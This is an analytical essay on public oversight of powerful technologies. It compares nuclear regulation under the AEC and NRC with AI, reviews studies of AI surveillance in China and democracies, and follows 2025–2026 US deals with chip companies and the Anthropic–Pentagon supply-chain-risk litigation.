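| Second layer | Taxpayers, up to $500 million | The owners of all 95 large reactors, up to about $15.8 billion between them |
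| Anything above that | The victims, unless Congress voted more money | The victims, unless Congress votes more money |

If an accident in the early years had done $2 billion of damage, insurers would have paid 3% of it and taxpayers 25%. People living near the reactor would have borne the other 72% unless Congress helped them.

No American accident has come close to the limit. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million in today's money. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three Japanese reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics of the Act call it an unjustified subsidy, and supporters reply that victims can count on money they might never get through ordinary lawsuits. Both points seem right, since a company facing unlimited damages could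 go bankrupt before paying them.

The cap also made safety depend more heavily on inspection, because it removed much of the financial penalty for the worst accidents. Glaeser and Shleifer recommend inspection when firms grow too large for the courts, but the inspector in this case was the AEC, which also had the job of getting reactors built. However, the industry had to accept more scrutiny in return for the cap, its most valuable privilege, and Anderson's amendments gave outsiders access to documents and hearings.

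### How outsiders challenged the AEC

Little came of this for some years. Then American utilities' reactor orders jumped from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by half while its caseload grew about sevenfold. Many of the new plants were at least four times as large as any running when utilities began ordering them. In a plant that size, a melted core might break through the containment building around the reactor, so protecting the public depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had fully tested.

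In late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the water ran out through the break that caused the simulated accident. The model differed in many ways from a working reactor, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet and withheld it even from the Joint Committee. The committee's right to be informed did little good when the agency wanted to hide something embarrassing and the committee didn't know what to ask for. In the Detroit case, the committee had relied on a worried commissioner for information.

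The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969, attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) new reactor cooling standards. Public hearings on the standards lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the agency's own experts. Meanwhile, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, had challenged the agency's radiation limits. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, and they later raised that figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but the AEC still proposed guidelines that would cut permitted radioactive releases to about a hundredth of the old level.

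A court ruling did the most damage to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at licensing hearings only if someone there raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it.

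The judges could decide this by reading a statute, without understanding reactors. This court made a regulator do more than it wanted, whereas the Supreme Court in the 1890s had weakened the railway commission by reading its powers narrowly. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal and told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight the industry's political battles.

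### Why Congress split the agency and ended the committee

Nuclear critics wanted a separate safety regulator because they thought the AEC was too close to the industry, a problem known as regulatory capture. The industry complained that licences took too long. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. Both sides could therefore support a split while hoping for opposite results. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces how the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 divided the AEC. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled safety and a separate agency handled research and development.

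The Joint Committee was losing power as well. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chair, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's consent. The committee's members couldn't agree on how to respond, or on whether to keep promoting nuclear power. Other committees began to take over parts of its work, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it by law that September. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* chapter now gives ordinary committees the right to be kept "fully and currently informed".

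The people who had gained from the old arrangement lost little when it ended. Members of the Joint Committee still had seats on other committees, because serving on it had never counted against their other assignments. Nuclear companies kept their licences and their liability cap, which now covers new reactors licensed through 2065. This may be why there was so little resistance to ending such a powerful committee.

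Pressure to build reactors faster continued after the regulator was separated from the promoter. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner to be fired by a president. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the rewriting as part of a federal effort to increase the number of American reactors.

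### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The government could control nuclear energy partly because reactors and bombs need fissionable material, which is hard to make and which the government owned. Inspectors also had few places to visit, since the country had only 14 power reactors operating or under construction in 1962.

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear energy is limited. Nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, while "AI" covers a wide range of uses that are hard to contain. An atomic bomb is expensive to build and difficult to hide, but AI weapons may be neither. Private firms also lead AI research. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022.

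This is convincing about the use of AI but less so about making the most capable systems. Training them takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, as Carvalho's figures show. A government could keep track of chips and large data centres somewhat as the AEC kept track of uranium. But a finished model, unlike plutonium, is a file that can be copied. If its owner publishes it or a thief copies it, controlling the chips no longer keeps it in a few hands. Inspectors might therefore oversee how a few companies train their leading models and still have little idea what people everywhere do with copies.

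Private ownership makes a larger difference. In the 1950s companies needed the government's permission, fuel and insurance to run a reactor, and Anderson used that need to get public hearings. AI companies built their leading systems without any of these, so legislators have less to bargain with. They could still offer protection from lawsuits in return for published safety reports.

Governments could also nationalise AI companies. Chesterman points out that Britain did this to the East India Company in 1858, once it seemed too dangerous to leave an army and a territory in private hands, but he sees no appetite for doing it with AI now. Nationalisation would give the state the kind of control over AI that the AEC had over nuclear energy in 1946. It would not guarantee oversight, since the AEC owned its laboratories and still hid their results. Much of what the public learned about reactor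 safety came from people the agency couldn't silence, including its own scientists and one of its commissioners. A state-owned AI project would need similar people, legal protection for them when they speak, and courts willing to hear the resulting cases.

Chesterman also thinks that AI has so far produced nothing as frightening as Hiroshima, which showed the world what nuclear weapons could do. After a disaster, Congress might pass an AI law as quickly as it passed a nuclear law after the bomb. But legislators in 1946 were also frightened enough to accept secrecy rules that kept most of them ignorant about nuclear energy for decades.

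## AI and state capacity in China and in democracies

AI can give a government both power and new information about its citizens, whereas nuclear energy made the American government more powerful without giving it such information. Police can use AI to find a face in a crowd, and tax officials can use it to pick out suspicious returns. AI might increase a state's capacity to police and tax while the state still struggles to find out what an AI company is doing. The best measurements so far concern facial recognition, and most of them come from China.

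### Protests and police purchases in China

Economists have usually expected autocracy and innovation to hinder each other, because growth erodes a ruler's privileges and a ruler who can seize a company discourages people from starting one. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition is an exception, that is, whether it helps rulers stay in control while police contracts help companies develop it.

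The evidence comes from three sets of records. News reports described 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. A finance ministry database held about 3 million government contracts, and in 28,023 of these, police or other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Chinese companies also have to register new software with the government, and these registrations provided a count of each company's products.

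Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's summary figures, about 18 more episodes of unrest in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

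Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather can also affect incomes and tax revenue, but allowing for both made little difference.

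### Whether the technology prevented unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of it could make the technology look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different places during weather that usually brings it. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the rise was 0.69, a quarter less. Larger stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the rise by more than half, but more cameras alone made no difference.

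AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run local governments had both newer technology and less unrest. But police AI was not randomly assigned to prefectures, and those that bought more of it may also have controlled people in ways the data don't record. In two of the study's four versions, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

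The unrest counts also come from the news, so if the places with the most AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the counts would fall there without any drop in protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats show a similar pattern even though some are more sensitive than others. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

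The study also bears on the argument that AI will free rulers from depending on people. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. If this continued, fewer officers would be on the street to refuse an order to break up a crowd. But the police still needed people to interpret what the system found and to make arrests. This is a small version of the change that Bullock and colleagues predicted, in which software replaces a hierarchy of officials.

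### What the companies gained

Chinese companies benefited too. After winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of nearly half. Around five of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts did worse as a result.

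Whether police contracts help more than other government contracts is less certain. In the simplest comparison, a police contract led to almost 10 more products than a contract with another public body, such as a hospital, in a prefecture with as much unrest. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to four, which could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. The split between commercial and government products is also approximate, because the algorithm that sorted them had a median accuracy of 72%.

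The arrangement between the Chinese state and its AI companies looks like an elite bargain. The state gets surveillance, and the companies get revenue and access to police data that their competitors can't easily obtain. The bargain may also ease a commitment problem, which is that no court can stop China's rulers from seizing a company. Beraja and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that rulers who keep needing new AI have a reason to leave its makers alone. If they are right, the bargain could last without independent courts, and neither side would need anything from the public to maintain it.

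### Protest in China since the study

Protest continues in China. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, has logged 15,820 acts of dissent there since June 2022 (*China Dissent Monitor 2026*, 2026). It counted 5,343 in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that surveillance has not given the Communist Party the total control some feared. Surveillance makes it harder to organise, but it doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages. In 2022, protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some protesters openly criticised the national leadership.

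These figures are compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which estimates how much unrest there would have been without police AI. As China's economy slowed, more firms failed to pay their workers, so protests could have increased even while police AI prevented some.

Freedom House logged 846 protests in China between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but censorship could account for the whole fall. In February, China's internet regulator had told social media platforms to suppress content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If that halved the number of protests researchers found, they would otherwise have found about 1,700, compared with roughly 1,540 a year earlier. This is only a rough check, because the researchers also use other sources.

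Even before that campaign, Freedom House found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had disappeared. Hiding a protest may help a government almost as much as preventing it, because people who never see others protest have less reason to expect support if they resist.

### Selling surveillance to weaker democracies

Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, a pattern that did not appear in American sales.

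Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a purchase that year. They also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but not more of other advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues found no similar pattern in mature democracies.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw larger declines in election fairness. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the purchases caused this, since a government that wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less precise. This suggests that the buyer's aims may matter more than the seller's nationality.

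Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With only six transitions, even a gap this large could be due to chance. If the transitions had occurred at random among these 44 countries, the high-buying group would have had at most one about 11% of the time.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring an effect. They studied 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received Huawei equipment, they used countries that hadn't received any to estimate what would have happened without it. In autocracies, the equipment led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and punishment of people for what they wrote online.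 They found none of these effects in democracies.

Most of this equipment was for telecommunications, so the study is indirect evidence about AI, but it covers a wider range of repression than the work on facial recognition. Because some contracts were secret, the comparison group probably includes some countries that had Huawei equipment. Carter and Carter point out that this would make the true effects larger than their estimates.

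Democracies might differ for two reasons. Elected leaders may want the equipment mainly for cheap internet access, and courts, legislatures and journalists may stop those who want to use it for other purposes. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for oversight. If democracies are safe only because their leaders haven't wanted to misuse the technology, a new leader could change that quickly.

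Costa Rica illustrates the second explanation. After his election in 2018, President Carlos Alvarado Quesada quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other parts of the government. He later said he wanted it to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and the president closed the unit. Uganda's constitution also protects privacy, but the government ignored existing law and passed new laws that gave it more freedom to monitor people. Carter and Carter cite reports that Huawei engineers there helped the police intercept messages from the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei has denied.

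AI may make the most difference in countries that fall between China and the democracies. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added AI. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such a network can now buy much of the capability ready-made. That would let a weak state watch people without first winning the cooperation of thousands of informants. A facial recognition network is also hard to remove once it is connected to a national identity database, even under a different government. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) summarises a study by the Institute of Development Studies that found Chinese suppliers in all 11 countries and a chilling effect on journalists and ordinary citizens.

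### Surveillance by democratic governments

Established democracies use similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six such systems from the original idea to everyday use. The American case is Flock Safety's network of licence plate readers, the British case is police vans with live facial recognition, and the Dutch case is SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications. The others are the Israeli military's Lavender, Russia's Sfera and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang.

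Sania and colleagues found the features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ a good deal between the two. Governments reused administrative data for policing. Weak rules failed to deter misuse. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. The people who were supposed to check the systems' results often didn't do so properly, which made human oversight meaningless.

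An official who approves whatever the computer suggests isn't restraining a ruler, so a state can lose that check without dismissing a single person.

Control over these systems can fail in two ways. A security or military agency that runs a system centrally is often exempt from formal oversight. When several agencies and companies share responsibility, each can treat a problem as someone else's. Sania and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to fragmented systems of this kind. Their point is useful because dividing power does not always make it safer. Rival bodies check one another only if each knows what the others are doing and has a reason to object.

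Six cases can't show how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted the categories of surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English. They left out ordinary government uses of AI, many of which may be harmless, and secret ones, which may be worse. Finding the same feature in London and Xinjiang also doesn't show how much harm it does in each place. A Londoner can go to an independent court or vote for a different government, while a Uyghur in Xinjiang can do neither.

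### What the American staff cuts changed

Staffing changes also affect a government's capacity. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce heavily in 2025. If software took over the work of those who left, agencies would keep or even gain capacity. If it didn't, they would answer fewer calls, audit fewer companies and make more mistakes. In both cases, there would be fewer officials who could refuse or report an unlawful order.

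The loss of such people is therefore easier to establish than any gain in capacity. The government's 2023 inventory of AI uses isn't evidence of a gain, because it predates the cuts and lists what agencies used rather than what they achieved. A better study would follow one task, such as deciding benefit claims, and compare staff numbers, delays and errors found on appeal before and after an agency automated it. *AI-tocracy* did something like this for Chinese police by linking their AI purchases to later hiring and unrest.

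In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit agencies from within and receive reports of wrongdoing. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. AI played no part in the dismissals, but it could make the inspectors' absence more serious, because an automated agency has fewer employees who might notice an abuse and needs auditors who can examine its software.

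### The power to examine AI companies

Governments have also been trying to build up their own AI industries. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compares this with the way war once pushed European rulers to build stronger states. In Wang's account, leaders who fear falling behind in AI strengthen the state's capacity to raise money and gather data, direct industries and agencies, provide public goods such as research networks, and collect the information they need to make policy.

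Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and reports that states did more where leaders saw sharper rivalry. But Wang chose all four countries because they had increased their capacity, so the study includes no case where leaders felt the pressure and failed to respond. The evidence also consists largely of speeches, strategies and new institutions, and new institutions may be ineffective, as the American railway commission was in its early years.

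Greater capacity of this kind doesn't necessarily help a government oversee companies. Wang notes that large technology companies control much of the digital infrastructure, so governments often have to work with them to carry out their plans and therefore have a reason not to slow them down with inspections.

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States soon followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither started with a legal right to demand a model for testing, so they relied on agreements that companies could refuse. Voluntary access can still produce useful tests, and experts may learn more from a cooperative company than from a hostile one, but access is least certain when a company has something to hide.

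The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission compel companies that make general-purpose models to provide documents. The Commission, which works through an AI Office, can also test the models itself. It can fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

Such a fine deters more when the AI Office is more likely to discover a breach. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year is thinking of skipping a legally required safety test. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the company cares only about money, it will skip the test when doing so saves more than the fine it expects to pay.

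| Chance that the AI Office discovers the breach | Fine the company should expect on average | The test gets done if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €60 million | €60 million |
| 25% | €150 million | €150 million |
| 50% | €300 million | €300 million |
| 75% | €450 million | €450 million |

Hiring enough experts to raise the chance of discovery from 25% to 50% would deter the company as much as doubling the fine. Hiring would probably work better, because in Glaeser and Shleifer's model a larger penalty gives a company more reason to fight or corrupt the regulator. Oversight therefore needs both legal powers and skilled staff, as the history of Congress's atomic energy committee also suggests.

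### Strong toward citizens, weak toward companies?

Hammond expected governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies and to grow weaker as a result. Most of the evidence on policing suggests the opposite, at least in autocracies, where facial recognition and Huawei equipment seem to have given states more power over their citizens. Established democracies use the same kinds of tools, but there is less evidence that the tools have increased repression there.

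The evidence on companies is less direct because it concerns legal powers, not results. Britain and the United States gave their police surveillance tools, while the bodies meant to test the most advanced AI needed companies' permission. Such a state could end up with much power over citizens and little over companies, although none of these studies measures both in the same country. The European Union has a better legal basis for avoiding that outcome. China's government has power over both, but it uses its power over companies to protect the party rather than to inform the public.

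Buying AI systems gives a democratic government one source of leverage over the companies that make them, even without a new law. An agency can insist on the right to test a system, see records of how it behaves and cancel the contract if the company hides a fault. China's police contracts changed what companies produced, so large government purchases can evidently influence the industry. This leverage is strongest before an agency signs and weakens as its staff come to rely on the product. Officials can also use it against oversight, by threatening to withhold contracts from a company that refuses to help with something it considers dangerous.

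## Washington's deals and disputes with AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The American government buys AI, subsidises AI chipmakers and decides where they may sell their chips. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump's administration used these powers to obtain money and shares from chip companies. It also tried to cut off Anthropic, a frontier AI company that refused to let the military use its models without limits. Officials negotiated most of these matters one company at a time, much as state legislatures did when they granted special charters.

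### A share of chip sales to China

In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, an AI chip that the company had weakened to meet earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could have their licences if they gave the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. On $10 billion of sales that the companies could not make without licences, the government would get $1.5 billion and the companies would keep $8.5 billion before costs.

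The deal's legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The companies agreed to pay because they couldn't sell otherwise, which weakens any defence by the administration that the payments were voluntary. Congress never voted on the arrangement. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the deal mattered more as a precedent than as a source of revenue.

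In December, Trump offered Nvidia similar terms for the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government's share at 25%. The administration gave this deal a firmer legal basis in January 2026, when Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China would first pass through the United States for testing, so the government could tax them as imports.

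Officials defended the sales by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and that it was better for them to depend on American technology. That is a serious argument for granting the licences, but not for taking a 15% share. The payment doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose to the United States, and if they pose none, there is little reason to restrict them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that the arrangement would encourage the government to approve sales that help China's AI industry.

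### Shares in Intel and smaller chip companies

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to Chinese companies. The two men met four days later, and on August 22 Intel agreed to sell the government almost 10% of the company.

The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, at $20.47 each. They were worth about $10.7 billion at that day's closing price. Intel was already expecting the money. Grants it had won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $5.7 billion, and a programme for secure military chips provided $3.2 billion. News reports often give the total as $11 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

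The new agreement also benefited Intel by removing two conditions of its earlier grants, which had let the government reclaim money in some circumstances and share in certain profits. The government received no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. The public therefore acquired a claim on Intel's value but no new way to learn what the company does. In 1957, by contrast, Senator Anderson used the nuclear industry's need for a liability cap to obtain public hearings and published safety reports.

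Congress had approved the subsidies but had not voted to turn them into shares. The administration relied on the commerce secretary's discretion over the terms of awards. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, objected that Congress never meant the law to give the government a major stake in any company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*).

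The administration continued to seek stakes in companies despite the objection. In December 2025 it moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a startup developing lasers. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million in return for minority stakes. GlobalFoundries could receive $300 million, Kepler $245 million and Multibeam $140 million.

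Trump also wanted stakes in the companies that develop AI models. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described discussions with OpenAI in June that had not settled the details. By July the reported figure was 5% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Both articles described negotiations rather than a final agreement.

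### Are the deals industrial policy or favouritism?

The best defence of the stakes is that taxpayers already bear much of the risk. The country has good reason to want more chip factories at home instead of depending so heavily on TSMC, but a factory takes years to build and may fail. With a plain grant, taxpayers share the loss if the factory fails, while shareholders keep most of the gain if it succeeds. The Commerce Department gave this reason for the seven stakes, and Trump made a broader version of the argument for AI. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he wanted the American people to benefit from the companies' success.

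Government ownership can also follow general rules. When Congress rescued the banks in 2008, it required the Treasury to take rights to buy shares in the publicly traded companies it helped. The main programme then offered standard terms to every bank that qualified, and more than 700 took part. Intel's case differed because officials renegotiated a single company's grants after Congress had passed the law and the company had won them.

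Critics worry that the government will favour companies it partly owns, such as Intel. It can set tariffs, grant export licences and award military contracts, all of which affect Intel's competitors. The government has little financial incentive to play favourites, because if a new rule reduced Intel's value by $10 billion, the government's stake would lose about $1 billion, which is trivial beside the federal budget. The political incentive may be stronger, since a president who has boasted about an investment won't want his own regulators to damage it.

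If the government owned a stake in OpenAI, that conflict would extend to the oversight of AI, because the government would decide how strictly to test a model while owning part of the company selling it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role when it hid the results of its cooling tests.

So far, the chip deals look more like pressure on companies than special privileges for them. New Jersey once took stock in a railway and gave it a monopoly in return. Intel got no monopoly, and its competitor GlobalFoundries was later offered money on a similar condition. Nvidia and AMD had to share revenue to get something that other exporters get without doing so. But pressure can make companies dependent. If one angry post from the president can threaten a chief executive's job, and a deal can remove the threat, other companies have a reason to seek the president's goodwill before they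 need it.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms of use for military customers had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as purely contractual limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

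In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated.

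The department replied that it didn't want to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide what is allowed. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers decide, at least until a court hears a case, whereas a prohibition in the contract also gives the supplier a say.

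Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, feared that Anthropic's say over Claude's use could extend to decisions during a battle. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. No military could safely wait for a company's answer during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

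### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

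Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on March 3. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had ended or blocked their use of Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

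OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place there. Like the spared citizen in Weingast's model, rival AI companies had an obvious reason to stay out of the dispute. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting for themselves, technology trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges. North and colleagues' theory relies on organisations like these.

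### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it, and challenges under one of them must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her in March, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

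Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The 2010 law in the case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. The law also didn't allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

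The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law, by two votes to one on September 25. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to make it fail. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the person doesn't need a bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Anthropic can't change a model the military already has, but it shapes each new version's behaviour in training, and the military will need new versions.

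Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him pointing out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 while the department gave it more work. The department acted only after the company refused a contract term.

This timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop a company that sells boots to the army from buying Claude for its own accounts. Lin ruled on that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on Claude's removal from the department's supply chain. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the two courts disagree about the government's motive, which a higher court may have to settle.

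The broad reading of the 2018 law could affect every AI supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Competitors' models are also black boxes, and every company that trains a model shapes what it will refuse to do. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the secretary can choose which suppliers to exclude. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats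 it had in mind.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

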